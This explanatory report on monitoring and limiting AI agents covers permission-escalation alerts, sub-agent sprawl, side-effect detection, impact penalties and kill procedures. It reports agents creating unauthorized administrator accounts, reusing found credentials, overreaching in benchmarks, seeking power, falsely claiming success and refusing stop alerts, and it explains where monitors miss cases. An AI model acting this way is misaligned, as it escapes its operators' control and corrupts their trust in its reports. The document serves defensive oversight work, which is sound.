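An inventory that updates every hour can be an hour late. For access that could do serious damage, the operator also needs alerts on *permission escalation*, which is when an agent comes to hold wider access than the operator gave it for its task. Four kinds of event should trigger one:

- The agent, or an account it controls, receives a new role, such as administrator.
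- The agent creates or receives a key, or starts using one it hasn't used before.
- A role or key that the agent already holds comes to cover more systems or actions, for example when permission to read a database becomes permission to change it.
- Someone changes an access rule, so that the agent or an outsider can reach something they couldn't reach before. The public load balancers in the July incident are an example.

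An agent can gain access through a change that doesn't mention it by name. If the agent belongs to a group of build tools, and someone gives the group access to payroll records, the agent gains that access too. The monitoring software should therefore work out everything the agent can do through all its groups and accounts before and after each change, and compare the two.

The operator also has to decide whether an alert fires when an agent requests a permission, when it receives it or when it first uses it. Suppose an agent asks at 10:00 for permission to change a company's customer database. A colleague approves at 10:05, and the agent makes its first change at 14:00. An alert on the request gives the operator five minutes to object before the approval, and an alert on the grant gives almost four hours to revoke the permission before the agent uses it. An alert on first use arrives with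 the first change, unless the database holds the change until someone confirms it.

| Alert on | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The grant | Agents that never ask |
| Grant | Any use of the new access | Credentials that the agent finds, because nobody grants them |
| First use | Further use, and the first use too if the system waits for confirmation | Use at services the operator can't monitor |

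Codex has controls that apply when an agent requests more access. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex runs with network access off by default, and an approval policy determines when it has to stop and ask. Vaughan, who writes about Codex, describes *hooks*, small programs that can intercept a request for wider permissions and grant access to one folder at a time. OpenAI also offers a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions. In a preliminary test on records of the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, though OpenAI ran the test knowing what had gone wrong.

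Alerts on access requests miss an agent that takes access without asking. On 26 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, agents in an earlier test exploited a flaw in the package server and created two administrator accounts, nine minutes apart, without requesting either. An alert on new administrator accounts could have reached OpenAI that evening.

OpenAI did get an alert the next day, but it was about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. This was a reasonable mistake, because scanning is easy to explain as part of a search for security flaws, much easier than new administrators on a package server. OpenAI didn't find an unauthorized account until 5 July, after heavy activity had knocked the server offline. By then, almost nine days had passed since the agents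 created the first one.

The alert could have gone unnoticed if it had depended on the package server alone, because an agent with administrator access might be able to delete the server's records. The server should send each event to a separate system as soon as it happens.

On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended, OpenAI's security software detected unusual identity-related requests from the package server's roles, and the resulting alert exposed the incident. An alert on new grants might not have fired, because the roles already existed, but the agents were using them in a new way. OpenAI's own identity systems couldn't have sent a first-use alert for the 14 users' credentials, because the agents used those credentials on Hugging Face's systems.

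To find out sooner when an agent uses credentials it has found, an operator can plant a fake credential where the agent might look and set an alert for any attempt to use it. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires", a category that includes such traps. No legitimate task needs the fake credential, so false alarms should be rare. But an agent may not try it, so the absence of an alert doesn't show that the agent has left other credentials alone.

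Real keys can also have alerts for the first time a caller uses them. Improvado would have had to give each script its own key, because 161 scripts already used the forbidden key and one more caller might not have stood out. The benchmark's first call with another script's key would then have been enough to warn someone.

### Sub-agents

The inventory should include sub-agents, since the agent gains them and they may hold whatever it passes on. For each one, it should record which agent started it, when it started and stopped, and which credentials and roles it has. If an agent copies its key to 20 sub-agents, they can still use the key after that agent is stopped.

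The inventory should also include the permission to start sub-agents. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that cancels any earlier instruction to wait for the user's request before starting sub-agents. Vaughan advises against using it without a limit on total tokens. Turning on this setting widens what the agent may do, so it should trigger an alert like any other change to access rules.

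A limit on how many sub-agents each agent may start is weaker than it looks if sub-agents can start their own. With a limit of $b$ per agent and $k$ levels below the first agent, the total can reach

$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^k$$

If each agent can start up to five sub-agents, three levels of sub-agents can total 5 + 25 + 125 = 155. The operator should cap the total for the whole task, or stop sub-agents from starting others.

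The number of sub-agents running at one time can also be misleading. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, rulestack reports on a single prompt to Anthropic's coding agent that ran for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived sub-agents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, about two-thirds of the total, averaging 106 million each. A cap of 25 sub-agents at a time would have allowed all of them. An end time for each sub-agent would have been more useful, because someone would have had to decide whether the work was worth continuing.

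Sub-agents may also inherit their parent's conversation history, including any credentials in it. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, compares two similar Codex jobs. One started 360 sub-agents from a long conversation, the other started 352 from a new session, and the first used 2.6 times as much of the user's allowance. The poster thinks this happened because each sub-agent began with a copy of its parent's history. According to a reply based on Codex's code, that is largely right, but Codex leaves out some material, such as records of tool calls. If the user had typed a password into the long conversation, all 360 sub-agents might have received it. An operator should either start sub-agents without the history or assume that they all hold any credential in it.

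An agent can also start helpers that its own software doesn't count. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a report of Codex launching further Codex tasks from the command line instead of through its standard delegation tool. A count of processes on the machine would have included these tasks, which a counter attached to the delegation tool would have missed.

The helpers may come from another company. In October 2026, a user asked Claude Code to recreate a 63-second video in a particular animation style. Fakti.bg's *Claude distributed a task to 161 OpenAI sessions* reports that Claude Code found Codex on the user's computer and planned to divide about 700 frames among 161 Codex sessions. The user says the sessions ran, but the published evidence is an image of the plan, so outsiders can't tell how many ran at once or what they cost. Nothing suggests that Claude Code broke into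 an account.

For a case like this, the operator would need to combine the process list with each provider's session records. The starting inventory should also have listed Codex, since a second agent that is already installed and logged in is as accessible as a key in a settings file.

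## Detecting unusual side effects without too many false alarms

An inventory doesn't show the damage an agent does with access it already has, such as deleting records, overwriting files or emailing customers. A *side effect* is a change that the task did not require. Side effects are hard to cap because the normal amount of change varies so much between tasks. A cap of 1,000 deleted records would stop an agent halfway through archiving old accounts, yet let an agent assigned to repair a test delete 999.

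A fixed rule can also flag harmless work. The monitor in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) treats 60 or more requests a minute from one source as suspicious. When a test program sent it about 250 samples a second, false alarms rose sharply because the rule reacted to the speed of the test, not the content of the samples.

*Anomaly detection* compares each run with what is normal for that kind of task and raises an alarm when the difference is large, so it doesn't need a single limit for every task.

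### Building the monitor

The operator first chooses signals, which are counts of things the agent changes. Suppose an operator runs agents on three kinds of task and tracks four signals. The table shows the level that 99% of past runs stayed within.

| Signal | Repairing a test | Archiving old accounts | Sending a newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Records deleted | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
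| Messages sent | 1 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Outside hosts contacted | 2 | 1 | 3 |

These counts should come from the database, the mail server and the firewall, which are better sources than the labels on the agent's tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's supplier mark it as read-only or destructive. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that these labels are advisory under the specification, so a tool marked read-only might still delete something.

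Next, the operator scores each run against past runs of the same kind. If $k$ of $n$ past runs had a count at least as high as the new one, the score in bits is

$$s = -\log_2 \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

This is close to the measure of optimization power with past runs as the default. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the new run itself, so the score stays finite even if no past run matched it. With 1,023 past runs, a new record scores 10 bits.

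The last step is to set a threshold. At 7 bits, each signal would flag about 1 normal run in 128, so with four signals, up to 4 in 128 (3%) would set off at least one alarm. To keep that figure below 0.4%, the operator needs a threshold of 10 bits per signal, which requires at least 1,023 past runs of each kind of task.

A harmful run can have normal counts. For example, an agent that emails a confidential file to a stranger may send only that one message. The monitor should also look for actions that no past run took, such as contacting a new host or changing a file outside the project. *TraceAegis* (2025), which was tested on agents for clinic triage and procurement, goes further and checks whether the recurring parts of a run meet set conditions. Such a check could catch a purchase made without prior approval, even if the number of purchases was normal.

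*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines the *miss rate* as the share of bad runs that raise no alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* as the share of harmless runs that do. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, lets the user choose the threshold. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that catch most attacks but also raise alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs.

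Another useful check is whether a monitor beats flagging runs at random. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that looked for wrong answers, in a setting where 56% of answers were wrong. One part of the monitor fired 62 times and was right only 24% of the time, so flagging answers at random would have done better. This was partly because its search for suspicious numbers matched list numbers and parts of dates.

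Simple detectors can work well if the operator fits them to the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for cases where agents claimed success after failing. Lightweight classifiers based on word frequencies, calibrated for each domain, found 4 to 8 times as many cases as the best language-model judge for the same amount of human review. This is some evidence for calibrating a monitor to each kind of task, although false claims of success aren't side effects.

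### Slow accumulation

Checking each action separately misses harm that builds up slowly. If an alarm fires when one action deletes more than 100 records, an agent that deletes 90 at a time can delete 4,500 in 50 actions without setting it off. An alarm on the running total for the task would catch this.

Totals naturally grow in long tasks, though, so a limit that suits a one-hour job will go off during most 20-hour jobs. One solution is to subtract an allowance for each period and add up only the excess:

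$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - a)$$

Here $x_t$ is the count in hour $t$ and $a$ is the allowance. Suppose agents normally send two messages an hour, the allowance is three, and the alarm fires when the accumulated excess reaches 10. An agent that sends five an hour will trigger the alarm after five hours. An agent that sends exactly three an hour will never trigger it, even though it sends 504 in a week, so the operator also needs to track the total.

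Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. Claude Code brings in a person after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This count includes only blocked actions, so 40 small deletions that each looked acceptable would not add to it.

The baseline can also drift. If an operator recalculates it every week and deletions grow by 5% a week, each week will look normal compared with the last, but after a year the agents will be deleting almost 13 times as much. Comparing each month with a fixed earlier period would reveal the growth.

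### Penalizing lost options

Before language-model agents were common, researchers had the more ambitious plan of building a penalty for side effects into the agent's own objective. They measured side effects by how an action changes what is possible afterwards.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily the agent could still get to each state of the world. The reachability of state $s$ from state $x$ is

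$$R(x;s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;s)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;s)$ is the number of steps that plan $\pi$ takes to get there and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The penalty is the average reachability lost compared with a baseline state, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent deletes a file. If restoring it from a backup takes 10 steps, the reachability of the earlier state falls from 1 to about 0.35. Without a backup it falls to 0, so permanent deletion costs more.

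*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), considers goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, present it, the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

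$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_0$ is a baseline action such as waiting. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of the baseline values $Q_i(s,a_0)$, then maximizes its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the result.

For example, suppose one auxiliary goal is to produce reports from an archive and another is to store new data. If the agent waits, it could collect 10 for each. If it deletes the archive, it could collect 2 for the first and 14 for the second. The penalty for deleting is 8 + 4 = 12, or 0.6 after dividing by 20. Suppose deleting also earns a task reward of 1, while waiting earns 0. When $\lambda$ is 1, deleting scores 0.4, so the agent deletes the archive. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 lowers that score to −0.2, so the agent waits.

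The extra storage counts against the agent because AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Taking an administrator's role would incur a large penalty because it would help with most auxiliary goals. The auxiliary goals needn't reflect what people care about. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly generated goals made agents behave conservatively while still doing their tasks, though the tests used very simple grid worlds.

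*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) explains that the baseline for measuring side effects is difficult to choose. Comparing the world with its starting state penalizes the agent for changes that other people make. Comparing it with a world in which the agent never acted can reward the agent for undoing good work. For example, an agent that prevents an outage could reduce its penalty by causing the outage later. A third option compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so each effect counts once and waiting adds no penalty.

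### What a deployed monitor keeps

A deployed monitor keeps AUP's comparison with a default and its use of several rough measures at once. It doesn't calculate the best an agent could do for each auxiliary goal, because nobody can do that for a language model with a cloud account. Overman and Bayati list the need for this calculation as one of AUP's three main limitations. The others are that AUP has no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable.

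Their own method replaces the $Q_i$ with any scores an operator can obtain, such as a smaller model's rating of whether an action stays within scope. It then adjusts $\lambda$ after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the violation rate the operator will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha$ at 2% and $\eta$ at 0.5, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.49 and each safe action lowers it by 0.01. Each violation therefore takes 49 safe actions to cancel, so the long-run violation rate settles at 1 in 50 or less.

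In tests on coding tasks, weaker models used this method to restrain a stronger model with a harmful objective. In text-based games, it substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's score. The violation rates came close to the targets in both settings. But the method needs feedback after each action on whether that action caused a violation, and an operator may not discover a bad deletion for weeks. A guarantee about the average rate also doesn't prevent one of the permitted violations from destroying a company's only backup.

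### Objections to these measures

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP protects the agent's own options but not other people's. An agent that deletes a family's photographs may still be able to pursue its auxiliary goals just as well. The problem is worse in a variant that tracks only how well the agent could do its assigned task. If the agent's task is to design viruses, this variant would penalize it for reading a biology textbook, because that makes it more capable, but might not penalize it for accidentally releasing a virus.

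Accidents can be catastrophic without giving anyone power, as the virus example shows, so it isn't enough to reply that an agent without much power can't greatly reduce anyone else's. A monitor can handle this more simply by directly counting what other people lose, such as deleted records that belong to other users.

Another objection is that penalties discourage useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that did favors for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Among favors designed as traps, a penalty for side effects reduced the share that harmed the absent team from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced how often agents granted favors, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier edits seemed to help agents find safer ways to keep granting favors.

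A monitor outside the agent doesn't change what the agent is trying to do, so it avoids some of this drawback. But it misses some harm, and people spend time on its false alarms. How much of each occurs depends on how often agents cause side effects.

### How common side effects are

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized, and ordinary software counted any other change as a side effect. Agents caused at least one side effect in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. They also did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and checking only for task success would have missed those side effects.

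Many cases came from ambiguous requests. An agent asked to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two might pick one without asking. The benchmark counts any change made before the agent asks for clarification as a violation, and agents made such a change in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. Excluding those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs had side effects.

When three reviewers judged what the user had authorized, they reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the software on 72 of them. They had no majority on others. Counting only changes visible outside the workspace lowers the overall rate to 7.6%.

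*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar results for coding agents. It ran 10,000 harmless coding tasks with four agent frameworks and five models, compared the files before and after each run, and checked for specific kinds of overreach, such as copying a live password into a new file. It flagged 19.51% of runs, with rates from 4.8% to 57.2% depending on the framework and model.

The framework explained 56% of this variation and the model 21%. An operator who changes the software around a model should therefore build a new baseline, even if the model stays the same.

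Neither benchmark measures how often side effects occur in ordinary use, because both research teams designed tasks to tempt agents into overreaching. Qu and colleagues also steered their tests towards the scenarios that triggered the most overreaching, and their file comparison flags some additions that a user would have accepted.

Small changes in a request can also greatly affect how an agent behaves. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code never overreached on a set of tasks that stated what it was allowed to do, but overreached in 17.1% of them when they removed that statement. A baseline built from carefully worded requests may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves when users write requests in a hurry.

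### The SysAdmin benchmark

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) looks for power-seeking, which is narrower and more worrying than carelessness. It defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. For each task, it counts only what the agent does beyond the minimum resources and permissions needed. For example, an agent may take administrator access if it needs that to create a user, but giving itself permanent access without a password counts as excess.

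They tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer. Each run had 10 tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. Each model did 10 runs under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged each task from the agent's commands and stated reasoning.

| Condition | Tasks the judge flagged |
|---|---|
| No added pressure | 2.00% |
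| Threat to terminate the agent if it passes under 70% of tests | 1.00% |
| Warning that reviewers will look for shortcuts | 2.14% |
| Both | 2.14% |

The threat didn't increase power-seeking overall, though the test had so few cases that it could easily have missed a small effect. The most common excess was changing the environment without authorization, followed by gaining resources.

Two human reviewers then checked the judge's work. Of 51 flagged tasks, they confirmed 40 and rejected 11. Azarm and colleagues used these results to correct the rates, with a formula equivalent to

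$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{p - f}{h - f}$$

Here $p$ is the share of tasks the judge flagged, $f$ is the judge's false-alarm rate, and $h$ is the share of power-seeking tasks it flagged. They estimated $f$ at 0.004 and $h$ at 1.

| Model | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
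| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate probably overstates how much it sought power. It could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions, inventing the details. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination. An operator would still want to know about it, because installing software for a task nobody assigned is a side effect whatever the cause.

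Grok 4 Fast had a clean record, but it usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks under any condition.

As a positive control, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs, and human reviewers agreed. This shows that the judge can recognize blatant power-seeking, but it is weak evidence that the judge would catch subtle cases.

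The human checking leaves a larger gap. Reviewers checked a random sample of 51 of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed, and agreed that all were harmless. They looked at more, without reporting how many, and assumed that the judge was right about the rest. At 95% confidence, finding no misses in a sample of 51 is consistent with the judge having missed up to about 5.7% of the tasks it passed. That would be around 157 cases, compared with the 40 the reviewers confirmed. The extra checks make a number that high less likely, but the estimate of $h$ is still much less certain than it looks.

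The judge found power-seeking more often in longer tasks, with a rate of 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer. More turns give an agent more chances to go wrong, which might explain part of this. If the short tasks averaged four turns and the risk per turn was constant, we would expect a rate of about 4.4% at 18 turns. The link between task length and power-seeking held after accounting for which task the agent was doing, but within individual models it was clear only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. This is a reason for monitors to spend more review time on long runs.

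Some agents also refused to stop. Azarm and colleagues sent agents alerts during tasks, telling them to abandon their work. The alerts included a verification code that the agents' instructions had mentioned. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Grok 4 sometimes treated the alerts as attempts to override its safety rules. The benchmark counts these refusals separately, so they don't affect the rates in the table.

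Opus argued that an attacker could have copied the code, since the alert arrived as a user message rather than a system message. The suspicion had some basis, because agents should be wary of unexpected instructions, and the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message partway through. Still, an operator can't rely on an alert to make an agent stop.

### Why most alarms may be false

In SysAdmin, 40 of the judge's 51 flags were correct (78%). The other 11 were false alarms among 2,760 harmless tasks, a rate of about 0.4%. The share of correct flags could be far lower on ordinary work. If only one task in 10,000 involved real power-seeking, the false-alarm rate stayed the same, and the judge missed nothing, a million tasks would produce 100 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones.

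| True cases | True alarms per million tasks | False alarms per million tasks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 70, as in SysAdmin | 14,300 | 3,900 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 2.4% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows. The number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all tasks are harmless, while the number of true alarms falls with the number of true cases. At 10 minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend almost seven hours finding each true case in the last row. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be true.

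Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real problems. Claude Code's reviewer first applies a quick, cautious filter, which flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. A slower check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%, but the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

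That 0.4% is also a rate per action, unlike SysAdmin's rate per task. If errors are independent, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic lets the agent try another approach after a block, so most false alarms lead only to a retry.

False alarms do more harm when they go to people, because people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less, but a reviewer whose alarms are 97% false also sees mostly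 harmless actions.

A monitor can raise far fewer alerts. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from its own deliberate tests. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% would have produced at least 80,000 alerts on 20 million runs. OpenAI says the monitor caught everything that employees reported separately, though it could have missed problems that nobody noticed.

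Operators can also raise the share of alarms that are true by having people review only the tasks where harm would be hardest to undo. Suppose 2% of the million tasks delete data permanently or send something outside the company, and these include half of the 100 true cases. At the same false-alarm rate, reviewers would get 50 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 38% of alarms would be true instead of 2.4%. The other 50 cases would go unreviewed, which is acceptable only if backups or automatic checks can deal with them.

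## What should happen when a limit is reached

When an agent reaches a cap, the software that enforces it can notify someone, slow the agent down, pause it until a person approves the next action, or cut off its access. Most operators will need a combination, because each response fails in a different situation.

### Four responses

| Response | How soon it limits the damage | Cost to useful work | Dependence on a person |
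|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | When someone reads the message and acts | None | Complete |
| Slow down | At once, but only partly | Delay | Someone must eventually decide what to do |
| Pause for approval | Before the next action | The agent waits for an answer | None to pause, complete to continue |
| Cut access | As soon as services refuse the agent | Ends the task, perhaps halfway through a step | None to stop, complete to restart |

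A notification helps only if someone has time to act on it. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes a gateway, a program that an agent's model calls pass through. By default, it warns when an agent has spent 80% of its budget, and it refuses further calls at 100%. If the warning comes at a share $w$ of the cap $C$, and the agent spends at rate $r$, the time left to react is

$$t = \frac{(1-w)\,C}{r}$$

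If an agent with a $10 cap spends $1 an hour, a warning at 80% of the cap comes two hours before the limit. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill spent about $833 a minute, so the same warning on a $100 cap would have come 1.4 seconds before the limit. The gateway also puts its warning in a line of data that normally only software reads, so the operator has to arrange for it to reach a person.

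Slowing the agent down gives that person more time. If the accounting agent had been limited to five calls a minute, someone who took 20 minutes to respond would have found $330 of new charges instead of $16,500. AWS recommends slowing agents during sustained high use and cutting off individual sessions that are out of control. Slowing an agent doesn't stop a single large purchase or a server that is already running.

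A pause prevents the next action, but it needs a rule for when nobody answers the request for approval. The safest rule is to refuse the action after a set time and start shutting down. Otherwise, if an agent asks for approval at 6 p.m. on Friday with two $3-an-hour servers running, the servers will cost another $378 by 9 a.m. on Monday.

### Matching the response to the cap

The choice depends on how quickly harm can grow, whether anyone can undo it, and how often the limit stops legitimate work.

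| Cap | Response before the cap | Response at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls and other small charges | Notify, then slow down | Refuse further calls |
| Purchases | None | Pause before payment |
| Servers | Notify | Refuse new ones and shut down existing ones at their end time |
| Ordinary permissions | None | Pause before anyone grants them |
| Credentials with a cap of zero | None | Cut all access and notify |
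| Deletions | Notify | Pause and check the backup |
| Alarms for unusual side effects | Notify | Pause only the actions that nobody can undo |

An agent that obtains the password to the payment system could do serious damage within minutes, and no ordinary task needs that password, so the software should cut off the agent's access without waiting for a person. An alarm for unusual behaviour should trigger a milder response, because most such alarms may be false. AWS also recommends a review before anyone gives an agent an expensive new tool or a costlier model.

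The operator must also decide what happens when the meter fails. Redpanda's gateway lets requests through if it can't read the budget or the spending so far. This keeps agents working during a fault and may be acceptable for model calls if the provider enforces its own limit. For purchases, refusing is better, as Dakota does when it can't work out a balance.

### Why the agent shouldn't have to cooperate

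An agent can refuse a message telling it to stop, and several models did so in the tests by Azarm and colleagues, even though the messages carried a valid code. An agent that complies may still leave something running, like the separate scripts that made paid calls in dev112's case. The stop therefore has to act on the credentials, network connections, machines and payment methods the agent uses. AWS advises enforcing cost limits outside the agent's loop so that nobody can bypass them by manipulating its instructions.

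Blocking model calls may not be enough to end the problem. When a budget runs out, Redpanda's gateway refuses calls with the same kind of error as an ordinary rate limit, and many programs respond to that error by waiting and trying again. The refused calls cost nothing, but a faulty loop could continue once the budget resets at the start of the next day, week or month. The operator should therefore end the session as well.

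It can still be useful to tell the agent that it has, say, two minutes to save its notes. The software should cut access when the two minutes are up, whatever the agent replies.

### Half-finished work

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. If the operator's ledger crashes before recording a $400 payment to a supplier, the supplier still has the money. As with a model call interrupted by a crash, the software should count the payment as spent and not repeat it automatically. Someone can then check with the bank before trying again.

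Stopping a task partway can do more harm than finishing it. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records to a new database and reaches its cap after 60,000. Any program that reads only one database will miss some customers, though finishing the move might have cost only another $2. To prevent this, the agent could copy the records in batches and keep the old database in use until all of them have arrived. An interruption would then leave unused copies, which are easy to delete.

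The operator should also set money aside for stopping. If $S$ is spending so far, including commitments, and $W$ is the most it could cost to reach a safe state, the software should start the stop when

$$S + W \geq C$$

Suppose the cap is $10, finishing the current batch could cost $0.80, and saving data and shutting down the machines could cost $0.70. The stop should then begin at $8.50. $W$ changes during a task, and may be close to zero while the agent reads files and much higher in the middle of a migration.

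A stopping procedure could go like this:

1. Refuse new purchases, machines, permissions and sub-agents, both for the agent and for everything it has started.
2. Let the current step finish only if the operator has marked it in advance as unsafe to interrupt, and only within a fixed time and the money set aside.
3. Cancel the agent's credentials, then end its sessions, sub-agents and other programs.
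4. Save the data on the machines it started and shut them down, unless other people now depend on them.
5. Cancel subscriptions and scheduled payments that nobody needs.
6. Ask each outside service which recent actions it received, and list any that remain uncertain.
7. Keep the logs, record what is unfinished, and require a named person to approve a restart.

Ordinary software with its own credentials should carry out these steps, because the agent may be the cause of the problem. The software can use the inventory of the agent's holdings to find what to shut down. Storing the saved data will usually keep costing a little, so someone needs to delete it later. If the agent has obtained an administrator's key, the software should skip step 2, since a broken migration is usually easier to repair than a takeover of the company's systems.

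### The market access rule

Stockbrokers have worked with limits of this kind for much longer than operators of AI agents have. Some US brokers used to let customers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name, without checking them first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Brokers have had to comply since July 2011. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, still gives the rule its own chapter in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

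The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires a broker to set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. Before an order reaches an exchange, automated controls must reject it if it would exceed a threshold, if its price or size makes it look like a mistake, or if it seems to be a duplicate.

Orders count towards the threshold when the broker enters them, not when a trade takes place. A customer with a $1 million threshold and $900,000 in unfilled orders normally can't place another for $200,000. The SEC rejected a commenter's proposal to block new orders only after completed trades exceeded the limit, because fast trading can build up exposure very quickly. The same reasoning supports reserving money before an agent makes a call.

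Some trading strategies place many orders and complete few, so counting every order in full can greatly overstate the risk. Brokers may discount open orders using a model of how many will go through, as long as they keep checking the model's accuracy. An operator whose reservations are several times the true cost could discount them in the same way, but would lose the guarantee that spending stays within the cap.

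Brokers can't satisfy the rule by sending an order and immediately cancelling it. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) points out that the exchange might execute the order first. An operator who lets an agent send an email or payment and then tries to recall it takes the same risk.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

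In the days before, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still contained an obsolete function that, because of a change in 2005, could no longer detect when it had filled an order. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders to fill 212 customer requests that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks and built up roughly $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

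From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff didn't usually read them, and nobody used them to find the fault once losses began.

Senior staff noticed the positions growing when the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, so staff had to know it already. At an average of $148 million a minute, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a perfect alert would have been too slow. An automatic block that took one second to work would have let through only about $2.5 million more.

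Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers while the router was still trading. This activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. When an agent is spending quickly, the operator should cut its access before looking for the cause.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

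### Citigroup's London desk, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, which created an order to sell $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the firm's systems handled the order.

| Stage | Value |
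|---|---|
| The trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system didn't accept | $7 billion |
| The trading system began working on | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
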